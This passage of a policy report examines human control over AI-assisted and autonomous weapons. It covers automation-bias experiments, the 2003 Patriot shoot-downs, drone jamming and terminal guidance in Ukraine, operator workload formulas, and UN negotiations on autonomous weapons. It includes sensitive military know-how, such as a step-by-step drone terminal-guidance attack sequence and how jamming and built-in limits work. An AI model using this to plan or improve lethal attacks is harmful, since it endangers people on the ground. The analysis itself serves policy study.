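joint accuracy = 0.6 × aid's accuracy + 0.4 × 0.85

In this model, an operator who is right 85 percent of the time on her own reaches a joint accuracy of 91 percent with an aid that is right 95 percent of the time, so the aid alone would do better. With an aid that is right 70 percent of the time, joint accuracy is 76 percent, and she would do better to switch it off. The aid becomes harmful when it is less accurate than she is, so armies shouldn't treat 75 percent as a safe minimum for every task. They would have to measure how well their operators perform without the aid, in the same conditions.

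### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people defer to advice when they can't tell how good it is. The first experiment involved 135 undergraduates and a humanoid robot, which was either in the room or projected on a screen. In each of 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each. Half carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilians.

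One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had shown enemies or civilians, heard the robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told them beforehand that it could make mistakes. It did not analyse any images and disagreed with them at random in half of the rounds.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of rounds, but after a disagreement their final answers were right in only 53.8 percent. In a second experiment, 423 adults in the United States, recruited online, changed their answers in 67.3 percent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their answers in 65.1 percent of disagreements even when the robot was a plain machine that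 gave its opinion in a text box.

It isn't always foolish to defer in this way. Suppose an operator is 55 percent sure of her answer and believes that her partner, who judges independently, is right 75 percent of the time. If the partner disagrees, the chance that she was right is

(0.55 × 0.25) ÷ (0.55 × 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.75) = 0.29, or 29 percent

A person should change her answer if her belief about her partner is correct. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task higher than their own (3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale), although nobody had shown them evidence of its accuracy. Soldiers would be in a similar position if an army gave them targeting software without telling them how it had performed in local conditions.

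Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real military identification. The participants were not trained soldiers, and they could not look at the marked image again. They were also less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. The experiments are stronger evidence that people defer to a machine when they are unsure than of how often a drone crew would do so.

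### Cadets and the public

People who can check the evidence seem to defer less. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with some features hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

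Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Among those who received AI advice, the estimated rate of switching was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for people with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. A short introductory course might therefore increase reliance on AI. But some of the advice was right, so not all of these changes were mistakes.

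For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent.

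Those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for factors such as age, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also responded more than the civilians to how thoroughly developers had tested the adviser. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases if it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 percent if testing was still under way, compared with 11.7 and 11.4 percent for civilians.

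This result is encouraging for armies, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The civilians took the test three years earlier, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because the number of trials suggests it includes rounds in which the advice matched the first answer and there was nothing to change.

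A more serious limit is that the test measured only errors of commission. An operator on the loop is more likely to risk an error of omission, failing to step in when the drone starts a wrong attack without warning. The cadets had to examine every aircraft before they received advice, so the result does not show how they would perform after an hour of watching a screen where nothing had gone wrong.

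Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied a longer working relationship. Sixty-two US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then faced an imaginary choice about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. When advised to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answer. When then given the opposite advice, 28 of these 30 changed it again.

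The robot was thus about as influential as the human, and 16 of the 30 cadets ended with their original answer. The dilemma had no agreed correct solution, so changing an answer was not an error in the way that misidentifying an aircraft is. Cadets are also younger and less experienced than the officers who would supervise most weapons, and neither study used an operational weapon's display.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

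During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries with trained crews shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as incoming missiles. On 23 March, an American battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence published its findings on the Tornado in 2004. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was flying straight towards them. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its airfield. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. Investigators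 thought the aircraft's equipment for replying had probably failed.

The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It focused on generic threats and paid too little attention to false alarms and the threats they would actually meet in Iraq. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

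The crew had a minute, four times as long as the drone operator in the hypothetical case, and could easily notice the object because its symbol was on the screen. They failed to understand what it was because nearly everything they knew about it came from the system that had misclassified it, and they had little independent information to check that against. More time would have helped in this case only because the aircraft was about to change course.

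In 2005, the Defense Science Board similarly found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, set off by an error in an automated aid and made easier by a practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, argued that automation had turned its crews from operators into supervisors, who spent long periods watching the system and then had to judge quickly whether it was wrong. The army still trained them largely through routine drills, which did not teach that judgement. Hawley believed that people are poor at this kind of monitoring, and that putting a human in charge of an automated weapon does not by itself create effective control.

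Crews can also reject correct information from the machine, which can be just as deadly. Before the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the plane, but the crew rejected that identification, according to Kahn and colleagues. Teaching crews simply to distrust the machine would have made that accident more likely. They need to learn when it is likely to be wrong, and they need another source of information to check it against.

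### Disputed approval times in Gaza

The most widely reported claims about hurried approvals concern the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 cited unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who described an AI system called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

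The claim that operators had only seconds to decide is "likely incorrect", according to Kahn and colleagues, who cite later reporting by the Washington Post. They attribute the military's use of Lavender to the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of how long officers spent on each target and what information they examined.

The time spent on each target matters, whoever is right about Gaza. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 in an hour, but only six if each takes ten minutes. Faster software pushes officers towards the first rate unless the army also adds reviewers, and Kahn and colleagues instead describe a reduction in staff. A US unit of 20 people using the Maven system matched the targeting performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Their comparison covers the speed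 and accuracy of targeting, but not how often the smaller team would catch an error.

### Alerts and training

Alerts save time only if operators take them seriously. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 attacks a drone begins are mistakes. An alert sounds for 9 of those 10, but also for 5 percent of the 990 valid attacks, or about 50. Only 9 of the 59 alerts, about 15 percent, would then be correct. An operator who has aborted several valid attacks because of false alarms may start to ignore the alert. Making it less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more mistakes.

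Some evidence supports training people on failures. Drivers responded faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and the findings on the Tornado included criticism of training that neglected false alarms. Laboratory research has also found that experiencing automation failures in training affects how people later use the system, although none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis on degrees of automation included such training.

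One reason to use a simulator is that it can show operators failures more often than real flights would. If the drone attacks the wrong object in one flight out of 500, an operator who supervises four flights a day will see such an attack about once every four months. In a simulator, an instructor could show her ten in a morning. But the car studies measured earlier takeovers within a single experiment, so they don't establish whether the benefit would last through four months of uneventful flights. Instructors can also simulate only the failures they know about, and an enemy will look for others.

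### Uncertainty displays and forced checks

A display could show the operator how sure the software is about each match. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that trained people can use such a signal, though the young civilians hardly responded to that information. But the signal is useful only if the software's confidence matches its accuracy. The US Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program would have shown an operator high confidence when she needed a warning.

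Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or take a lot of effort to follow. Designers who meet Amoroso and Tamburrini's demand that a weapon give reasons for the attacks it suggests would therefore have to test whether those reasons improve operators' decisions. The meta-analysis on degrees of automation found no benefit from clearer displays, but it had too few experiments to rule one out.

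Forced checks make the operator think before she accepts the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals, but they did not test the measures on decisions to kill. Their own results are a reason for caution, because participants had to commit to an answer before hearing the robot and still deferred to it in most disagreements.

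A check is likely to work better if the operator can consult evidence that did not come from the same software. In the aircraft test, participants could compare the shapes with a guide, and the cadets rarely followed wrong advice. Before approving a strike, the drone operator might have to mark a gun barrel and tracks on the original video, or confirm with another unit that no refugees were in the area. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently.

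But checks take time. If marking the barrel and tracks adds five seconds to the 13 that the operator needs with an alert, she exceeds the 15-second limit. The army could let the drone circle for another minute before it attacks, or require it to hold fire until she approves. If the drone must wait for her approval and she answers slowly, a tank may escape, but the drone won't kill the people on a tractor.

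That solution works for a drone that can wait, but not for a ship's gun when an incoming missile is a few seconds away. The gun's crew have to check earlier whether the surrounding sea and sky are clear enough to switch the gun to automatic.

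## What control remains when the link fails or one person runs many systems

An operator who spots a mistake in time can stop the attack only if her command reaches the weapon. In Ukraine it often doesn't, because both armies jam the radio links that most drones depend on. Even with a working link, an operator may supervise so many machines that she can't look at each one before it attacks.

### What a drone can do without a link

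A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the frequencies that carry the operator's commands and drowns them out. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. It describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones with powerful generators that cover much wider areas. Hills and buildings also block radio waves, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces says Ukraine's own jamming frequently disrupts its drones.

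Designers can program a drone to respond to a lost link in three ways. It can abort by holding fire and returning or landing. It can also follow earlier orders, such as continuing along its route until it reconnects, or finish the attack alone.

Aborting when the link fails is usually safest for civilians. But the portable jammers are next to the targets, so the link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres. If every drone aborted there, one jammer could protect a tank from all of them. Armies therefore have a strong reason to let software finish the attack, and it grows stronger as jamming spreads.

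Armies can also try to keep the link. Some pilots steer their drones through a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise can't jam, and some radios switch frequencies to avoid jamming. These defences can go out of date quickly. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned device was obsolete within three months. The team then developed a camera-based navigation system that lets a drone continue its mission when jammers block every radio and satellite signal.

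The response to a lost link can also depend on the stage of the mission. A commander could require a drone to return if the link fails before the operator has chosen a target, but let it finish the attack if the link fails afterwards.

### Terminal guidance step by step

Terminal guidance, also called last-mile navigation, steers a drone through its final approach to a target that the operator has already chosen. Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 is one of the most widely used systems of this kind. It works on small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the onboard camera. An attack has six steps:

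1. The pilot enters a PIN code to activate the targeting function, so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use it.
2. He flies towards the target area while the screen shows the strength and quality of the signal.
3. If he meets jamming on the way, he switches on a cruise mode that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed zone.
4. He finds the target in the video, confirms it by eye and activates the lock.
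5. The software tracks the selected point and flies towards it. While the link lasts, the pilot can make small corrections.
6. If the link drops, the software completes the approach.

In cruise mode, the drone follows earlier orders. In the last step, it finishes the attack alone.

Before the link drops, the pilot has chosen a specific object and decided to attack it immediately. Afterwards, he can't adjust the aim, choose another target or call off the strike. If the software is tracking a lorry that passes behind another one, it might follow the wrong lorry, and nobody could correct it. The drone still falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because a person selected the target.

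The farther the weapon is from the target when the pilot activates the lock, the more can change before impact. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the weapon flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres autonomously, which takes 4 to 40 seconds at an assumed speed of 25 metres per second. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers at most 60 metres in that time, so anyone who walks up to the target before impact was already within 60 metres of it at the lock, and the pilot had a fair chance of seeing them. A car travelling at 15 metres per second could come from 600 metres away, perhaps from outside the pilot's view. A soldier can surrender in a second or two, so even a short approach leaves time for a surrender after the lock.

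Longer ranges weaken the pilot's control. The Ukrainian company ZIR System makes software that can detect and lock on to a target from 1 kilometre away and operate autonomously at up to 3 kilometres. At the same assumed speed, a 3-kilometre approach would take two minutes.

### Claimed hit rates

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the strike success rate from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent and often reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures are based on interviews with people who build, buy or use the systems, most of whom have an interest in the systems' success.

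The size of the improvement also depends on which pilots are used for comparison. CSIS describes it as three to four times, although its ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times. Frontline operators said that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without such software, so for them the improvement would be only 1.4 to 2.7 times. Units may also use guided drones against different targets from those they attack by hand, which could make the improvement look larger or smaller than it is.

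A "success" can be imprecise. Ukrainian operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it may hit a tank without destroying it. More importantly for the law of war, a hit rate measures how often drones reached the selected object, not how often the pilot had selected the wrong one.

These claims are hard to check because the jamming that makes terminal guidance necessary also cuts off the video that would show whether it worked. Vovchuk, a software maker, told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that strikes couldn't always be confirmed visually because of heavy jamming around valuable targets. His company had sold more than 15,000 units of its targeting software, and he said strikes using it had definitely destroyed three tanks and many logistics targets.

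There is better evidence that pilots find the additional guidance useful. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot who goes by Mex said his unit could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without it.

The technology was still rare when CSIS collected its figures. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it ordered that year. Trench Art dates large-scale use on small quadcopters to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. The claimed hit rates therefore mostly predate this expansion, and both the software and the jamming have changed since.

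### Drones that search for targets themselves

A drone that searches for its own target may have the same camera and computer as one with terminal guidance, but its user decides much less about the particular strike.

| | Terminal guidance | Autonomous search |
|---|---|---|
| What a person chooses | One object seen on video | An area and usually a type of object |
| Last human look at the target | Seconds before impact, or up to a few minutes at long range | Before launch, if at all |
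| What the software does | Follows the chosen object | Finds an object, matches it to a profile and attacks it |
| What nobody can change without a link | The attack on that object | Every attack until the mission ends |

Ukraine may have tested such drones near the town of Chasiv Yar in 2024. The drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described the test in a New Scientist interview, quoted in Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026). Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to a mode in which software looked for targets and attacked them. They had no link and sent no video. Kokhanovskyy said his side knew that everything the drones found in the area would be dead.

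The evidence for this is thin, and part of it comes from Kokhanovskyy, who supplied the technology. According to the Ukrainian outlet 24tv, the unit later sent ordinary piloted drones to inspect the area, and Kokhanovskyy said they found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry. Nobody has published video of the attack, and finding bodies afterwards doesn't prove which weapon killed the soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed.

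Kokhanovskyy called the test a one-off. 24tv reports that Ukrainian rules require a person to make the final decision to strike, and an officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment said his soldiers use automatic lock-on and tracking but not drones that select and attack targets on their own. Yet Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports* (Thomas, 2026) relays a more ambitious claim with weaker support, an Atlantic report based on two anonymous sources about drones that could identify targets despite jamming. A Ukrainian presidential official denied that the project existed.

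The evidence on Russian drones is stronger. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who took captured V2Us apart found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects but no communication parts that would let an operator control the drones. The drones' behaviour in combat also suggested that they selected targets independently. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026.

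The best-documented case is a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that the Russian drone's users had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe its software was then supposed to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall on the way and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that it flew in a group of about six drones, none of which emitted radio traffic.

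The lack of an antenna is good evidence that no pilot steered the drone by radio, but it does not show that software selected the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The code is more informative. Ukrainian officials say the onboard computer was unencrypted and that its code listed the kinds of objects the drone was trained to attack. Kramer also reports that Nvidia, the US chip company, recognised its own minicomputer in photographs of the modules inside two recovered Russian drones. The photographs show what hardware those drones carried but not what it was doing, and Kramer does not identify either drone as the one that killed the three people. The case for autonomous target selection is strong, but it rests largely on an examination by one side in the war.

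Claims that this was a "first" also differ. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS claimed more narrowly that it was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The drone crashed before reaching its apparent target, so this was not clearly a case of mistaken identity.

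### How many machines one person can supervise

Armies also turn to autonomy because they have too few pilots. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using dozens of ground robots and drones but no infantry. CSIS notes that people still controlled the machines manually and remotely. If each machine needs its own operator, adding machines requires adding almost as many people.

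Roboticists call the number of machines that one person can run "fan-out", and estimate it as follows:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it before she can leave it again. Suppose a drone over open country can search alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of her attention. While it works alone, she can attend to four others, so her fan-out is

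60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 vehicles

The drones then reach a village, where walls hide vehicles and smoke spoils the picture. Each drone now needs help after 20 seconds, and she takes 20 seconds to understand what she sees:

20 ÷ 20 + 1 = 2 vehicles

Her fan-out has fallen by more than half, although she has the same drones and the same skill. If she still has all five drones, each needs 20 seconds of attention in every 40-second cycle, or half her time. Five drones therefore need two and a half operators. An army that assigns five drones to each operator on the basis of trials in open country will be short of staff in the village. (All the times are invented.)

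The formula overestimates fan-out even in open country. At a fan-out of five, the operator is busy every second, with no time to rest or deal with a surprise. The formula also leaves out the time she needs to remember what each drone was doing when she switches to it. If that takes 5 seconds per switch, her fan-out in open country falls to 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4.

The formula also assumes that requests arrive one at a time, but drones over the same village may all detect the same smoke or column of tractors at once. In the earlier takeover example, the operator needed 13 seconds to recognise a mistaken attack and had 15 seconds to stop it. If three drones begin attacks together, she can check only one in time. The other two strike unchecked if she is on the loop, but hold fire if she is in the loop.

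An army could raise its fan-out just by giving operators less time for each decision. If the operator spends 5 seconds on each drone instead of 15, the formula gives 60 ÷ 5 + 1 = 13 vehicles, but it doesn't measure how well she judges their targets.

### Trials with swarms

OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tested swarms of small air and ground robots and considered teams of up to 250. Adams and colleagues published field studies from the programme in 2023. According to the summary in *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, one person was able to supervise 100 robots of different types, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

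One person could direct the swarm partly because others looked after the machines. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by one of the teams in the programme, describes five human roles that developed over five large field experiments. A commander followed the overall situation, an operator turned the mission plan into tactics for the swarm, and a health engineer monitored the network and individual robots. Field officers and support staff did the remaining work.

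The OFFSET result of 100 robots is also consistent with a fan-out of two or five, because the operator gave orders to groups, while the formula describes someone who attends to each machine in turn. Group orders may be enough to move robots or search buildings, but they do not give anyone time to judge each strike. If 100 armed robots each found a target and the operator needed 13 seconds per target, checking them all would take almost 22 minutes.

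In another DARPA contest, teams sent robots to explore underground spaces, with one human supervisor per team. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) reports that one team designed its robots to need very little human input, but found in the field that quick intervention sometimes helped. During the first event, the supervisor noticed that robots were reporting objects in the wrong places or as the wrong types. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until improvements to the controls reduced it. Fan-out therefore depends on the interface as well as on the robots and their surroundings. Supervisors also need time to notice errors, and one who was fully occupied with moving the fleet might have missed those false reports.

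These trials involved no enemy fire, and comparable workload measurements for soldiers in combat do not appear to be public. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines operator workload when a swarm changes size during supervision, as is likely in battle, where swarms lose machines and receive replacements.

Some swarms may lose contact with their supervisor altogether. In a separate DARPA programme called CODE, one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, and some trials took place without communications or satellite navigation. In Ukraine, true swarms had not got beyond small experiments by March 2025. CSIS found no confirmed Russian use of the swarms that the manufacturer Kronshtadt had promoted since 2021, but it found that Russian V2U drones used visual markings to coordinate as a group. Coordination that relies on cameras can continue despite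 jamming, but it can also continue when a commander wants to call the group back.

### Controls that need no link

When nobody can communicate with a weapon, the only controls left are those that people built into it or set before launch.

| Control | Change it catches | Change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | Anything that happens after the deadline | Refugees who arrive before the deadline |
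| Geographic boundary | A tank that drives out of the area into a village | Civilians who enter the area |
| Target-type limit | Armour that leaves, so that only lorries and tractors remain | A tank whose crew is surrendering, or one that friendly troops have captured |
| Self-deactivation | A weak battery, a failed sensor or a mission without a target | Any change that no sensor registers, such as a ceasefire |

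An expiry time needs only a clock, so it is the hardest of the four to jam. It limits how far people can travel before a strike. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second can cover 1.8 kilometres in a 20-minute mission, so if nobody is within that distance of the search area at launch, nobody can walk into it before the mission ends. For cars at 15 metres per second, the empty zone would have to extend 18 kilometres, which is impossible along most fronts. For terminal guidance, the clock could start when the link fails, and a 30-second limit would then prevent any strike based on a view more than 30 seconds old.

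A geographic boundary works only if the drone can measure its position. Suppose enemy jamming blocks satellite signals and the drone's position estimate drifts by an illustrative 2 percent of the distance flown. After 20 kilometres, the error could reach 400 metres. To stay inside a 4-by-3-kilometre rectangle, the drone would have to keep 400 metres from each edge, which would shrink the search area from 12 to about 7 square kilometres. Camera navigation can correct the drift by comparing the ground with stored images, as Ukraine's long-range drones do, but snow or smoke may hide the landmarks.

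Limits on target type depend on the recognition software, so they are least reliable where the surroundings differ most from the training images. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software, according to Tom's Hardware. This may save the tanks, but a drone that fails to recognise its intended target could fly on and identify something else as a target.

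Self-deactivation matters most for one-way drones, which can't return. A drone could disarm its warhead and land, but it would leave explosives on the ground and its computer for the enemy to recover. Ukrainian investigators learned about the Russian software partly from drones that came down intact. An army therefore has reason to make a failed drone destroy itself, which endangers anyone underneath. Without a link, a weapon can't receive further input, so it can comply with the US directive's termination rule only by ending the attack.

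Surrender is the hardest change for these controls to detect. A captured Russian soldier quoted by CSIS said he had seen only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. A soldier can raise his hands to a drone's camera if a pilot is watching, but if the link has failed, nobody sees the gesture. A rule that the drone may attack only vehicles would protect a soldier standing alone in a field, but not a crew that stops its tank, opens the hatch and waves a white cloth.

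Combining strict limits can cover some of these gaps, but built-in limits enforce whatever the person who set them intended. According to the Ukrainian account, the drone that reached Zaporizhzhia was limited to a specified place, a petrol station in a city, and a specified type of target, most likely the station's propane tanks.

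## Who should set the conditions, binding rules or national commands

An army that sets its own limits on where autonomous weapons may operate can choose an area that includes a petrol station in a city. Governments have spent three years drafting common limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but still disagree about whether those limits should be legally binding.

### The draft of December 2025

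The CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) included the main features of conditional autonomy in its draft of 18 December 2025. Its members had agreed on the wording only provisionally and had not decided whether it would become a treaty or voluntary guidance.

One clause forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Like the ICRC's reading of existing law, this clause could permit the area-search drone on an empty plain and forbid it there the next day if refugees are crossing.

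The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American directive's term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". The amount can vary with the situation and has no set minimum, but the draft then lists measures that states "should" take. The table applies four of these measures to the drone.

| Measure | The drone on the plain | What the wording leaves open |
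|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Tanks and troop carriers, 20 minutes, 12 square kilometres, two missiles | All figures |
| Prevent the system from significantly modifying its mission parameters without a human, including through real-time learning | The drone may not add lorries to its target profile | What counts as significant |
| Ensure timely deactivation "and/or" build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | An abort command, or a clock that disarms the missiles | Whether anyone must be able to recall the weapon |
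| Keep to a defined perimeter and attack only military objects | The marked rectangle and armoured vehicles | Whether a bus that is carrying troops qualifies |

Another measure is to place the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and takes proper account of ethics.

The words "and/or" matter most when a drone's communications are jammed. A drone that nobody can reach would still satisfy the deactivation measure if it disarmed itself after 20 minutes, although it could not respond to a ceasefire before then. The word "significantly" could matter as much. Few people would object if the drone's software moved the edge of the rectangle by 50 metres to allow for navigation errors, but a series of small changes could move the search area into a village even if no single change looked significant.

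Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns Over Elements for*, reports that some observers at an online consultation on 28 January raised the problem of the word "significantly". Some also wanted the draft to require legal reviews, testing and training, rather than only recommend them. Others objected to a clause that let states keep forbidden weapons for training and developing countermeasures.

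### How predictability entered the text and left it

The December draft asks states to use realistic simulations and training to make sure that commanders and operators understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, but it does not mention predictability or reliability. According to Acheson, participants at the January consultation complained that previously agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing.

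The words were back by the summer. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a new version on 5 June and put it into a draft final report on 7 July, according to his opening statement in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026). The UN's transcripts of these meetings are machine-made and unofficial. According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) of the July draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how a weapon operates. The draft also called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". For the drone, that would mean trials in smoke and among farm vehicles as well as over open ground.

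In a statement delivered on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft as it was or strengthen it. By then the chair had circulated alternative wording that replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript of the debate, Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest continuous human control of the weapon. Israel's delegate argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it.

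Delegates also argued over whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, though their details could differ. Canada replied that they depended on context and were not cumulative obligations. Bangladesh objected that wording such as "can limit" could make the safeguards optional. The chair's alternative had also dropped the limit on the number of engagements, which the ICRC, Egypt, Ireland and Portugal wanted to restore. Without that limit, permission to operate for 20 minutes over 12 square kilometres could cover two strikes or 200, depending on how many weapons the army sent.

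On 3 September, the chair presented a revised draft. He had dropped the paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful weapons because some states thought "shall" sounded like a treaty and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. He kept some contested terms and added explanations of them, according to the United Nations transcript. Armenia's delegate welcomed the new text's safeguards on reliability, so they were evidently still in the draft the day before the deadline.

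The group officially adopted its report on Friday 4 September, although delegates finished early on Saturday after the chair proposed to "stop the clock". Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons. It attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

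| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned | Required, with traceability and explainability | Removed |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | A human must be able to assess ethical considerations | Removed |
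| Law that applies | International law, in particular IHL | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |

When the chair presented the report in September, at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he described the last item slightly more broadly, as international law applicable in armed conflict. He also mentioned a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement is close to the December wording, so the final report is roughly where the group began the year on predictability and reliability, though it is weaker than the December draft on ethics and design.

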